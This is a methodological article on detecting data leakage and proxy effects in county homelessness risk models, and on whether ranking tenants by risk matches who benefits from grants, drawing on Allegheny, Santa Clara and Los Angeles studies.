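The analyst first removes the days column and retrains the model, then removes every column that comes from homelessness services and retrains it again. The second removal has to include referrals, shelter counts for every time window and any flag for missing dates.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this in steps with their health survey, which they used to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. They sorted the features by risk of leakage before training any models. The two riskiest were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, which doctors may well record because of a heart attack.

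| Features available | Number | AUC, ten models | PR-AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891 to 0.893 | 0.43 |
| Without the heart diagnosis and chest scan | 37 | 0.840 to 0.844 | 0.26 |
| Also without past stroke | 36 | 0.831 to 0.836 | 0.24 |
| Only what people can report themselves | 15 | 0.818 to 0.823 | 0.22 |

Removing two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, from plain logistic regression to a large pretrained network. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. The loss looks much larger in PR-AUC, which fell by more than a third, so an agency working from a short list should measure the change in precision when it runs this check.

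The size of the drop in performance after removing a feature isn't enough to identify a leak, because removing a sound predictor also makes a model worse. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected the chest scan because of what they knew about medicine, and they learned only how much the model's performance depended on the scan when they retrained without it.

Vajiac and colleagues do not report either step for Allegheny County. If precision fell much lower when the days column was removed and the counts and durations were kept, the dates would contain information those columns lack. The drop could reflect a real effect of recent events or an error in how the analyst counted the days, so the code for that column would be worth rechecking.

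If precision fell close to the base rate when the model had no homelessness history to use, the model would be doing little more than ranking past service users. Its predictions could still be accurate, but the agency would have to worry much more about people who never use the services.

### 6. Report people with and without a history separately

Overall precision can look good even when a model works for only one group. Allegheny's random forest, for example, missed nearly everyone who became homeless for the first time.

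Low recall for tenants with no past homelessness on a shared list can have two causes. The model may be unable to tell which of these tenants are at higher risk, or it may rank them sensibly among themselves but always below people who have been homeless before. To find out which, the analyst can rank only the 3,800 or so tenants with no past homelessness and take the top 100. A random 100 from that group would include about one person who became homeless. If the model's top 100 includes five or six, the model has learned something useful about this group that recall on the shared list doesn't show.

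The same check works for the 240 tenants with a history, where a random draw of 100 would include about 11. If sorting them by date does no better, the number of days adds nothing beyond whether a tenant has a history.

This check can also reveal a cohort chosen with hindsight. People coded "never" for time since last service should have a low risk. If their recorded risk is higher than that of people whose last episode was long ago, the analyst may have built the cohort from a list of later shelter clients.

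Recall is uncertain when it is based on few people. Finding 2 of 44 people is a recall of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%. Combining several test dates gives a larger sample, although a tenant who faces eviction repeatedly will appear in it more than once.

### 7. Compare importance scores across methods and dates

Importance measures differ in what they measure, so the analyst should calculate at least two or three of them on held-out people, using the metric the agency cares about, and repeat the calculations for every test date. A feature that ranks first by one method on one date may do so by chance.

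Vajiac and colleagues say that past use of homelessness services and of mental and behavioural health services predicted homelessness on all their test dates. That consistency is evidence that a predictor is sound, but they describe it for groups of features, not for the days column itself.

Rankings can change for good reasons too. For the Open University students, the number of clicks was the top feature on day 7, with 57% of the importance in a boosted model. By day 56, the average mark ranked first, with 62% in the boosted model and 33% in a random forest. The order of the features was more consistent between methods than the size of their scores.

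If a feature's importance rises or falls smoothly with the time between the prediction date and the download, the analyst should check how the database stores that feature, because later visits may be overwriting it. An overwritten field has had years to change since a 2015 prediction date but much less time since a 2022 one.

### Whether importance scores expose leaks

An importance chart did expose a leak in Allegheny County, where it showed that the flag for an estimated age strongly predicted homelessness. The researchers caught the problem because nobody could think of a reason why a missing birth date should lead to a shelter stay, so they looked for an explanation in the database.

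A leaking recency feature would look plausible. People expect past homelessness to predict future homelessness, so a caseworker or analyst who saw the feature at the top of the importance chart would probably not question it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image models. They trained some models to depend on a misleading clue, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of young children, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They applied several popular explanation methods to the models, including ones that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on.

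When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, the highlighting methods usually pointed to it. When they explained only images without the tag, the explanations did not reliably show that a model relied on it. The methods also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. None of them handled the blurred background well.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Among people who had not been warned about a possible clue, the median rating for the faulty models was 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one. The explanations may have made them slightly more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people told what to look for, only the method that tests for a named concept brought the median down to 2.

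These were image models. Later studies of tables and text have had more success, but mostly where somebody already knew what a leak would look like. An agency's model is easier to inspect in one respect, because its columns have names, and a full importance chart includes the leaking column even if nobody suspects it.

The clearest example of feature importance exposing a leak is in *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which describes a data set for monitoring water quality. In an early version, the labels were calculated from some of the columns that the model used as inputs. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, but Shapley values showed that those columns and their copies had 99.7% of the importance, which made the leak hard to miss.

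Upendra and colleagues tried to find leaks automatically. In three databases, they planted columns derived from the outcome in the labelled examples the model learns from but not in the cases it has to predict, much as a leak would be missing in live use. They then ranked all the columns with an attribution method. In all five prediction tasks, a column planted in the main table ranked above a genuine one more than 90% of the time.

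Choosing a cut-off was much harder. With three planted columns in each task, the automatic cut-off caught all three in two tasks, but it also flagged 16 genuine columns each time. It caught two of three in another task and none in the last two. In the first two tasks, it flagged 17 genuine columns even when none had been planted, and removing them made the predictions worse. Importance may also be divided among several similar leaks, leaving each one below the cut-off. The researchers suggest testing highly ranked columns by removing them and running the model again, as in the fifth check.

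Explanations can also reveal leaks that date filters miss. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, predicted from doctors' notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They had removed notes from outside the permitted period, but Shapley values showed that the model still relied on words about discharge, because doctors write down their plans in advance. They found the words by combining these values with a prepared list of suspicious terms.

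After they masked those words, three of their four models no longer predicted next-day discharge for anyone at the standard 50% threshold, although AUCs stayed around 0.9. They blame the masking, but the results before and after it do not seem to cover the same patients, since about 22% went home the next day in the first set and only about 4% in the second. An agency that selects the 100 people with the highest scores doesn't use a threshold, so it would be less affected.

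People disagree about what counts as a leak even when they can see the features. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), expert reviewers judged whether phrases from UK employment tribunal documents gave away the result, and they agreed 73% of the time. "Days since last episode" would probably pass most such reviews because the name doesn't show which date the analyst counted from.

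### What automated diagnostics add

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents a package for the programming language R that collects several leak tests. It was designed for medical data, but most of the tests would work on a county's records.

| Diagnostic | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation gap | Shuffles the labels and compares the model's accuracy with what chance would give | Real signal and leakage both produce a gap |
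| Single-feature scan | Measures how well each feature predicts the outcome alone and flags scores of 0.9 or more | Misses partial leaks |
| Combined scan | Tests whether the features predict the outcome jointly | Also reacts to real signal |
| Duplicate search | Looks for nearly identical records in training and test data | Depends on the chosen similarity limit |
| Group association | Tests whether the split into training and test data follows batches or sites | Sometimes the analyst intended the split to do so |
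| Leaky-versus-guarded comparison | Runs a careless and a careful version of the analysis on the same splits | The analyst must already suspect a particular leak |

Korkmaz tested the permutation gap on 9,000 simulated data sets. When the real features carried no signal, the test detected three of four kinds of leak almost every time in samples of 250 or more. The fourth kind, the closest to a recency leak, used a later value of a measurement, and the test flagged it no more often than clean data. This was partly by design, because a later measurement can't leak information about the outcome when the data contain no signal. When the features did carry signal, the test flagged 84% of the clean data sets, so a positive result no longer indicated a leak.

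The single-feature scan rescales AUC so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

In a study of ovarian cancer patients, Korkmaz deliberately added a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature. The scan did not flag this feature because it scored 0.54, well below the limit of 0.9, but the combined scan detected a problem.

In the January 2019 cohort, a simple flag for past homelessness has an AUC of about 0.66 and a score of 0.32. If an extra month of records revealed 6 of the 70 labels, the score would rise to only about 0.38. The scan would catch a recency column that counted from the download date, since that would score 1, but a column that included one extra month of records would look like an ordinary good predictor.

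The package can also leave a gap between training and test periods, which helps when their records overlap. Korkmaz states that using it does not prove that an analysis is free of leaks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measures how much different leaks inflate results, but leaves temporal leaks and automatic detectors to future work.

### 8. Test against another system's records

None of the checks so far can reliably separate need from service use, because they all take their labels from the same records. To separate them, the agency needs an outcome that doesn't depend on someone going to a shelter. A hospital may note that a patient has no address, or a school may know that a pupil's family is sleeping at a relative's home. The county could also survey a random sample of tenants by phone.

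The two made-up counties from the previous section had identical shelter records. In County A, recent shelter users were four times as likely as others to become homeless, and in County B there was no difference. A survey of 200 recent shelter users and 200 other people would be enough to tell the counties apart. About 40 of the shelter users should report having been homeless in either county, compared with about 10 of the other people in County A and about 40 in County B.

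If the feature's advantage disappears with the new outcome, it was mostly predicting who uses the service. If the advantage shrinks but remains, the feature does help predict need, but less than it appeared to with the original outcome.

Vajiac and colleagues followed up the 100 tenants whom their forest ranked highest in May 2019. They counted those who became homeless and also report that 10 had mental or behavioural health crises. This suggests that some of the apparent mistakes on the list were people in trouble, but it doesn't test the model, because they give no figure for tenants ranked low and the model's inputs already included past crises.

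The second system will have its own gaps. People who avoid shelters may also avoid hospitals, and people who have lost their homes are harder to reach by phone. The most useful comparison is therefore with a system that misses different people, and a survey should report how many people in each group it failed to reach.

### 9. Run the model without acting on it

In a shadow deployment, the agency scores people in real time, withholds the scores from the staff who allocate help, and waits for the outcomes. Future records can't leak into the scores because they don't exist on the day of scoring. The agency should also save every feature value from that day, so that it has a dated copy for the second check.

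Of the 100 people on Allegheny County's September 2022 list, 22 used homelessness services within a year, compared with an average of 20 in the historical tests. A large leak would have made the historical figure much higher than the live one. With only 100 people, though, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 31%. The lower end equals the historical average for ranking by recency alone, so this result is only weak evidence that the full model beats that simple rule in live use. Vajiac and colleagues do not report how the simple rule did on the same day, although scoring both lists would have taken almost no extra work.

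Help that people receive in the meantime can lower the model's measured precision. Twelve of the 100 got rental assistance through the usual process, and 4 of those 12 still used homelessness services. Of the other 88, 18 did, or about 20%. If the assistance kept some of the remaining 8 in their homes, the model's true precision was higher than 22%, but no higher than 30%. Of the 18 who became homeless without assistance, 17 had never asked for it.

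More lists would narrow the interval. With four lists of 100 different people and an overall precision of 20%, it would be about 16% to 24%. Some tenants would probably appear on more than one list, so the gain would be smaller. An agency can check the results after a few weeks, as Allegheny did with its updated housing score, but early results mostly reflect people who were already close to a crisis.

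A shadow deployment uses the same label as the historical tests, so it won't show whether the model is predicting shelter use instead of homelessness.

### Decision table

If a result falls in the second column, the agency should stop and repair the data. If it falls in the third, the agency needs a better measure of need before it relies on the ranking.

| Check | Suggests leakage | Suggests a proxy effect | Fits a sound predictor | Cannot show |
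|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Latest record | A record is dated after the prediction date | – | All records are dated on or before it | Late entries and undated fields |
| 2. Saved copies | Values change more often for people who had the outcome | – | Few changes, equally common in both groups | Whether the label measures need |
| 3. Later dates, wider gap | Accuracy drops sharply at the first step | – | Accuracy holds or declines slowly | Leaks that recur in every period |
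| 4. Recency alone | Precision is close to the maximum | – | Precision is well above the base rate but far from perfect | Whether recency predicts need or service use |
| 5. Retraining | The days column adds far more than the other history columns can explain | Little accuracy is left without service history | Accuracy falls moderately and other features still help | Why a feature matters |
| 6. Separate results | People coded "never" have a surprisingly high risk | The model finds almost nobody without a history | The model beats a random draw in both groups | Homelessness that no service recorded |
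| 7. Importance scores | An implausible feature ranks high, or a rank drifts with the age of the data | The top features all count contact with one service | Ranks are similar across methods and dates | A leak in a feature that everyone expects to matter |
| 8. Another system | – | The feature's advantage disappears | The advantage remains | Gaps that both systems share |
| 9. Shadow deployment | Live precision is well below the historical figure | – | Live and historical precision agree | Whether the label measures need, or small differences from a single list |

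## From a risk ranking to a decision about who gets help

A county can use a model that passes all nine checks and still give grants to tenants whom the money won't help. The checks test whether a score predicts homelessness. A county with 100 grants to give also needs to know how much a grant would lower each tenant's risk, which a risk model doesn't estimate.

### Risk and benefit

The benefit of a grant for tenants with features x is the difference between two risks:

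benefit(x) = P(homeless | x, no grant) − P(homeless | x, grant)

The two groups in this table are hypothetical.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a grant | 40% | 12% |
| Risk with a grant | 36% | 3% |
| Cases prevented per 100 grants | 4 | 9 |
| Share of expected cases prevented | 10% | 75% |

Group A might be people with a severe mental illness, for whom a month's rent solves little. Group B might be people who have lost one job and are about to start another. A county that works down the list from the highest risk gives all 100 grants to group A and prevents 4 cases, when it could have prevented 9. This happens even though the predictions are accurate. Without grants, 40 of the 100 people in group A would become homeless, exactly as the model predicted, which is twice the precision of the Allegheny eviction model.

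Helping group B prevents more cases than ranking by risk only if the two groups respond very differently to grants. If grants cut group A's risk by more than 22.5%, to below 31%, ranking by risk would prevent more.

People at low risk also have little to gain. About 2 in 100 tenants in the Allegheny eviction cohort become homeless, so 100 grants given at random would prevent about 2 cases even if every grant worked. About 20 of the 100 tenants on the model's list become homeless, so grants to everyone on that list would prevent as many cases if they cut the risk by only a tenth. A risk ranking is therefore useful for avoiding grants to people who would have kept their homes anyway, but it is much less reliable for choosing between a tenant at 20% risk and one at 10%.

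Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same tenant both with and without a grant. Allegheny County's updated housing assessment was trained on people who did not get housing, so it estimates only the risk without help.

### Feature importance and response to help

In the hypothetical, suppose group A is everyone with a recent homelessness episode. Days since the last episode would then probably rank first by any importance measure, because it separates people with a 40% risk from people with a 12% risk. But ranking people by it would put those who respond least to help at the top of the list.

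A feature can also have no importance in a risk model and still determine who benefits from help. Suppose every tenant has a 10% risk, whether they face a one-off shortfall or can never afford the rent. A grant cuts the risk to 2% for tenants with a one-off shortfall and to 9% for the others. Recording the type of shortfall would not improve the model's predictions, since both groups have the same risk without a grant. Yet 100 grants would prevent 8 cases among tenants with a one-off shortfall and only 1 among the others.

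Importance also doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed, because it doesn't identify causes. Mental health crises could rank near the top of an importance chart whether they contribute to homelessness or are only a sign of poverty and isolation. A manager therefore can't tell from the chart whether better crisis care would reduce homelessness.

### Trials of financial help

The best evidence on benefit comes from programmes that ran short of money and had to turn people away more or less at random. The Chicago helpline study mentioned earlier, *The impact of homelessness prevention programs on homelessness* (Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog, 2016), used 4,448 records from 2010 to 2012. Only about 2% of families who called when there was no money entered a shelter within six months, so the 76% reduction for those who called when there was money amounts to about 1.6 fewer shelter entries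 per 100 callers. The researchers estimated that preventing one person's homelessness cost $10,300 and expected the cost to be much lower if the money went to callers with lower incomes.

*Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports the first randomised trial of financial assistance alone, run in Santa Clara County, California. The programme scored applicants from 0 to 29 with a questionnaire about their housing history, money and health. It helped everyone who scored above 13 and nobody who scored below 8. Applicants who scored from 8 to 13 were eligible for a computerised lottery, and 1,263 people took part. None could show they would be able to pay the rent after the assistance ended.

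The main results cover people who enrolled before the pandemic. Within six months, 4.1% of those who lost the lottery used services for homeless people, compared with 0.9% of those who won. After adjusting for differences between agencies and months, the researchers estimated that an offer of assistance reduced use of these services by 3.8 percentage points. About 68% of the winners and 12% of the losers received assistance, and the estimated reduction from receiving it was 6.8 points. During the pandemic, only 1.2% of the losers became homeless, so there was very little homelessness for a grant to prevent.

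The unadjusted reduction of 78% is close to Chicago's 76%, even though the Chicago programme accepted only people with a temporary problem and the Santa Clara trial enrolled people with no clear way to pay future rent. But both studies measured homelessness mainly through service records. Phillips and Sullivan also looked at changes of address, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether grants kept people from moving in with relatives.

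An earlier randomised trial in New York City tested a package of money, case management and other services. Phillips and Sullivan describe its effects as similar to those in their own study, but the trial's design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the other services. New York has a right to shelter, so more people use shelters there. Even so, fewer than 15% of families who applied for prevention services entered a shelter in the next two to three years, according to a literature review by LEO, a research lab at the University of Notre Dame.

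### Whether the people at highest risk benefit most

Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told Data-Smart City Solutions that money is not the deciding factor for some people and that those at very high risk probably need more than financial help. The county finds that many of them are entering the mental health crisis system, while families with children can often avoid homelessness with money alone.

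The trial results only partly agree. In Santa Clara, the effect was larger for people who had been homeless before, which supports ranking people by past homelessness. It was also larger for households without children, the opposite of what the Allegheny officials describe. When the researchers split the sample by predicted risk, the effect did not differ significantly between the two halves, but the trial had limited power to detect a difference. In Chicago, the callers with the lowest incomes benefited most, according to LEO, so the people in greatest need can also be the ones who benefit most.

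This evidence does not settle the question for Allegheny's list. The Santa Clara lottery left out the applicants with the highest scores, who got help automatically. Predicted six-month risk averaged 2.2% for applicants in the lottery's score range and 3.9% for those above it. Phillips and Sullivan extended their results to higher scores and found similar effects, but this assumes that the trend continues beyond the range they tested, and tenants with a 20% risk of homelessness within a year are far outside that range.

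Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a general pattern in five randomised trials, none about housing. The trials tested capital grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they predicted how badly every participant would do without treatment and plotted the benefit of treatment against that risk.

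In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but in the job training trial the average gain was about the same at every level of risk. The intervals were wide throughout because people with the same predicted risk responded very differently. Selecting people by risk tended to do better than selecting them at random, although the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials.

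The school trial was the only one in which selecting people by predicted benefit was clearly better than selecting them by risk. Most trials had too few participants, or too little information about them, to predict who would respond. Sharma and Wilder simulated a much better benefit model by letting the ranking use people's actual outcomes, and it beat the risk ranking every time. No agency could build such a model, and part of its advantage may be luck, since a pupil who happened to do well in a small class would look like one who responds strongly to small classes.

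### Learning the effect while serving people in need

A county could learn what its grants achieve by running a trial, but officials may be unwilling to turn away a high-risk tenant for research. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) proposes a compromise. Welle works for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, and the county supplied the data.

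In their design, everyone has some chance of getting help, and the chance rises with the risk score. An ordinary trial gives everyone the same chance. If p is a person's chance of getting help and outcomes vary equally with and without it, that person's contribution to the uncertainty in the estimated effect is proportional to

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

| Chance of help | Contribution to uncertainty |
|---|---|
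| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 6.25 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 99% | 101 |

Raising a high-risk person's chance of getting help from 50% to 80% makes the estimate of the help's effect only a little less precise, but raising it from 90% to 99% makes the estimate much less precise. A county can therefore give most of its help to the people at the top of the list and still learn whether the help works, as long as it never sets anyone's chance at 0% or 100%.

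Wilder and Welle tried this on records of 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They measured targeting by the share of people heading for a bad outcome who would get help. Their designs kept 90% of the best possible targeting and needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial. The usual alternative, comparing people just above and below a strict cut-off, needed 4 to 10 times as many and would have measured the effect only near the cut-off.

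These results come from simulations in which the researchers assumed the effect of the help. In the main analysis, it cut everyone's risk by a tenth. They assumed that the county could serve 15% to 45% of eligible people, whereas 100 grants cover about 2.5% of the eviction cohort. The design mainly measures the average effect of a programme, although a county can aim it at a particular group, such as the people at highest risk.

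A risk model can make such a trial smaller by identifying tenants at high risk. Suppose that a grant halves the risk of homelessness. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial needs about 200 people in each group if the tenants have a 20% risk, compared with about 2,300 if they have a 2% risk.

### The case for ranking by risk or need

A county can train a risk model on records it already has, but it usually needs an experiment to learn who benefits from a service. This is probably the main reason risk ranking is so common. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that about 76% of the algorithms it covered predict how vulnerable or influential people are, to decide whom to prioritise. The review criticises researchers for treating a prediction of risk as if it settled who should get a service, without asking which risks matter or what help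 is available.

Some people would put those at highest risk first even if they knew exactly who would benefit from help. In the hypothetical, 36 of the 100 people in group A become homeless despite the grants, and it can seem wrong to offer them nothing because their problems are harder to solve. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) describes caseworkers who face the same conflict when they allocate homelessness services. Federal guidelines tell them to put vulnerable households first, but their agency's funding depends on how many households it gets out of homelessness. The paper accepts that a very vulnerable household may gain little from intensive help and still deserve priority.

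An official can express this preference as a weight. Group A should come first if preventing one case there is worth more than preventing 2.25 (9 divided by 4) in group B. Sharma and Wilder found that the weight usually had to be larger in their simulated benefit model. A gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk typically had to count at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th before ranking by risk did better. They add that weights don't capture every moral view. Someone who thinks vulnerable people have a claim to help, whatever the result, has a reason to rank by vulnerability directly.

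Benefit estimates can also be unfair in a way that risk estimates are not. If a programme has never offered mental health care, people who need it will appear to respond badly to the programme, and a ranking by benefit would give them low priority because of the programme's own failing. It may be better to offer them a different kind of help.

A risk ranking also leaves out the option of giving everyone more help. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that an agency should treat a new prediction model as a policy change and compare its cost and results with those of other policies, including a larger budget. They point out that good predictions don't guarantee good results. For example, Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout seems to have had little or no effect on students' success.

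### Shelter entrants and the federal rule

Ranking people by risk comes much closer to ranking them by benefit when the help works for nearly everyone who gets it. Long-term housing subsidies may work this well. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* (Díaz, Martínez and colleagues, April 2026) cites trials showing that people who receive subsidised housing reliably stop being homeless. If so, the benefit of a home depends mostly on how long the person would otherwise have stayed in a shelter.

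The median shelter stay in the county is about two weeks, and fewer than 10% of people are still in a shelter 12 months after they arrive. A fifth of shelter users account for 64% of all nights. Arranging subsidised housing can take months, so most people would leave the shelter before a home was ready.

The researchers built a model that predicts, on the day a person enters a shelter, whether they will be homeless for a long time. It uses records of health care, court cases, employment and housing assistance.

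| Shelter entrants selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 41.1% | 3.3% |
| Top 5% | 36.6% | 14.7% |
| Top 10% | 31.3% | 25.1% |
| Everyone | 12.5% | 100% |

The model's AUC is 0.70. The 10% of people ranked at highest risk include only a quarter of those who go on to have long spells of homelessness, so the model is far more useful for choosing a few good candidates than for finding everyone who needs a home.

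The federal government gives priority to people it defines as chronically homeless, meaning those who have been homeless for at least a year without a break, or repeatedly over several years. According to Díaz and colleagues, this rule identified high-risk people at nearly the same rate as no screening at all.

That is surprising because past homelessness was the best predictor in the eviction study. But the eviction model compares people who have been homeless with people who mostly haven't, while everyone entering a shelter is already homeless. Someone who meets the federal definition on the first day of a new stay usually qualifies through repeated episodes, and people with many episodes may tend to leave quickly and come back. The result doesn't show that the rule is equally poor at identifying people who have already spent a year in a shelter.

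The researchers estimate that housing the people their model selects would prevent 2.4 times as many long shelter stays per home as the current approach, and more than twice as many as the federal rule. Allegheny County's summary instead compares the model with housing the average shelter resident. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the county now chooses people roughly at random, which seems doubtful because it has used a risk score for housing since 2020. The 2.4 figure is also close to 2.5, the ratio of the model's precision in the top 10% to the base rate, which suggests that the estimate assumes a home works about equally well for everyone.

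Ortuzar, Phillips and Sullivan studied temporary rental subsidies that Santa Clara County assigned at random. While the subsidy was active, the offer cut the number of people who were homeless by a third and shelter days by two thirds, but only about half of the people offered a subsidy managed to rent a home with it. If people with the most serious problems are also the least likely to find a landlord, ranking by risk will prevent fewer stays than the Allegheny estimate implies.

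Three of the four people who wrote the Allegheny study work for the county department that would use the model. The study acknowledges that it covers only one county and that better targeting doesn't create more homes.

### Rewarding time spent homeless

The federal rule can also discourage people from leaving a shelter. In their policy brief, Díaz and colleagues note that someone who leaves for a friend's sofa or another short-term arrangement may lose their place in line for a home. They also warn that starting the paperwork with people who would otherwise have left soon may keep them in the shelter longer. They don't estimate how many people respond to these incentives.

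A recency feature can create the same problem over a shorter period. Suppose two families lose their flats on the same day. One goes to a shelter for a week, and the other sleeps on a relative's floor. Six months later, both are behind on the rent again. The family that used the shelter has a high score because its recent stay is on record, while the other may have no history. Once caseworkers know how the score works, they have a reason to advise families to go to the shelter.

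Some programmes give priority to people who were homeless recently. Klingmann and Gross (2026), in *Serving Highest Needs*, studied about 55,000 applications to homelessness prevention programmes in six parts of the San Francisco Bay Area between May 2021 and July 2025. Applicants got priority if they scored above a threshold on a risk questionnaire or had been homeless in the last two years. A household whose last episode ended 25 months ago can therefore get priority only through its score, though it would have qualified automatically two months earlier. The programmes gave priority to 61% of applications, so they still had to choose among those applicants.

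If a model scores people on the day they enter a shelter, staying longer doesn't raise their score, though earlier stays still can if they are among the model's features. Prevention money might also change other people's behaviour. Phillips and Sullivan note that a larger programme could lead landlords to file for eviction to collect rent, or tenants to run up more debt.

### Los Angeles County's prevention unit

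Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit contacts people selected by a risk model, without waiting for them to apply or receive an eviction notice. It offers them four to six months of case management and an average of $6,469 in financial help. Researchers at the University of California run the model and describe its rules in California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*. The model scores only people who recently used a county service, and it excludes anyone who recently enrolled in homelessness services.

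The exclusion stops current and very recent shelter users from filling the list, but it doesn't remove people with a history of homelessness. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) describes the backgrounds of 1,620 people referred to the unit in 2022 and early 2023. Benefits records from the previous five years showed a sign of homelessness for about 73% of them, while only about 6% had used temporary housing or street outreach. A county that looked only at shelter records would have missed most of that history.

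The list also reaches people whom other programmes don't. In 2019 data, 10,672 people were on the list and 2,522 were enrolled in other prevention programmes, but only 42 were in both groups. An eviction-based model would miss many people at risk because 49% of homeless Californians had not held a lease in the months before they lost their housing, according to a survey cited in LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness*.

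But people who haven't used county services recently can't get a score, however close they are to losing their homes. Among people who could be scored and became homeless, the list left out 56% of Black people and 63% to 65% of people in other groups. These figures would be higher if they included people the model never scored.

The unit enrolled 335 of the 1,620 people. Over the next 18 months, 1.8% of those enrolled used temporary housing or street outreach. After adjusting for recorded differences, Blackwell and colleagues estimated the rate among people who did not enrol at 6.2%, so the rate among participants was 71% lower. That is 6 participants instead of about 21.

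The unit did not choose participants at random, and there are several reasons to be cautious:

- People who answer the phone and accept help may already be in a more stable situation. Participants had fewer arrests and mental health crises before they joined.
- The researchers counted outcomes from the day of referral, but the unit enrols only people who still have housing. Someone who became homeless before a case manager reached them would probably count as a non-participant who became homeless.
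- On the main outcome, which includes signs of homelessness in benefits and health records, the rates were 26.6% and 30.9%. That difference of 14% was not statistically significant.

The researchers also made a comparison closer to an experiment. The unit had assigned people to case managers at random, after allowing for language and family type, and some managers enrolled a much larger share of their people than others. Assignment to a manager whose enrolment rate was 13.3 points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by 12.7 points and lowered their use of temporary housing or outreach by 1.8 points.

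This supports the programme, but it doesn't measure the effect of enrolment. If enrolment were the only reason for the drop, each enrolment would have to lower the rate by about 14 percentage points (1.8 divided by 0.127), but the average rate was only 4.9%. Good case managers may have helped in other ways, or the estimate may be too high by chance. Blackwell and colleagues say that managers can affect outcomes through the quality of their work.

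The director of the California Policy Lab told LAist that 90% of people complete the programme and are still housed. She also said people on the list have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless within 18 months. If that risk is spread evenly, about 8% would become homeless in the first six months, so around 90% would still be housed at that point without any help.

A randomised trial began in February 2023, with results due in 2027. It needs about 1,000 enrolled participants because about 65% of the people it tries to help never enrol, which dilutes the measured effect. The unit has since raised its enrolment rate from 21% to 35%. New outreach specialists and other changes probably helped. The unit also now phones people about once a week instead of every three days. The old schedule was hard to keep up, and staff found that fewer calls made the offer seem less like a scam.

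### What caseworkers do with the score

In many agencies, a person makes the final decision and can ignore the model. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) recorded this in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child-welfare workers met to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of reports, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years.

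The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained why it must be wrong.

A common explanation was that the model relied too much on history. Workers expected a family with many past reports to score high and a family with none to score low, regardless of what had just happened. In one case, they decided not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

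The workers were partly right, since the score used no information from the current report and would not reflect a parent's relapse last week. But they also misunderstood the model. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model had no criminal justice data. Workers saw the score only after discussing the case, which may have made it easier to dismiss. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and workers knew that researchers were recording them.

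A homelessness score based mostly on days since the last episode could get the same reception. A caseworker who has read that a client left a shelter in March learns little from a high score that mainly reflects that date. A high score for someone with no history may tell the caseworker more, but the eviction model rarely identifies such people correctly. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, the risk score likewise came from past child-welfare records that workers could already see.

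Scores do change decisions in some places. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and they found no sign that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall could be because children were no longer living at home. The results may differ from Douglas County's because of who saw the score, since supervisors in Northampton were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny.

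Caseworkers might ignore a model's recommendations even if it predicted benefit instead of risk. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme was likely to help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.
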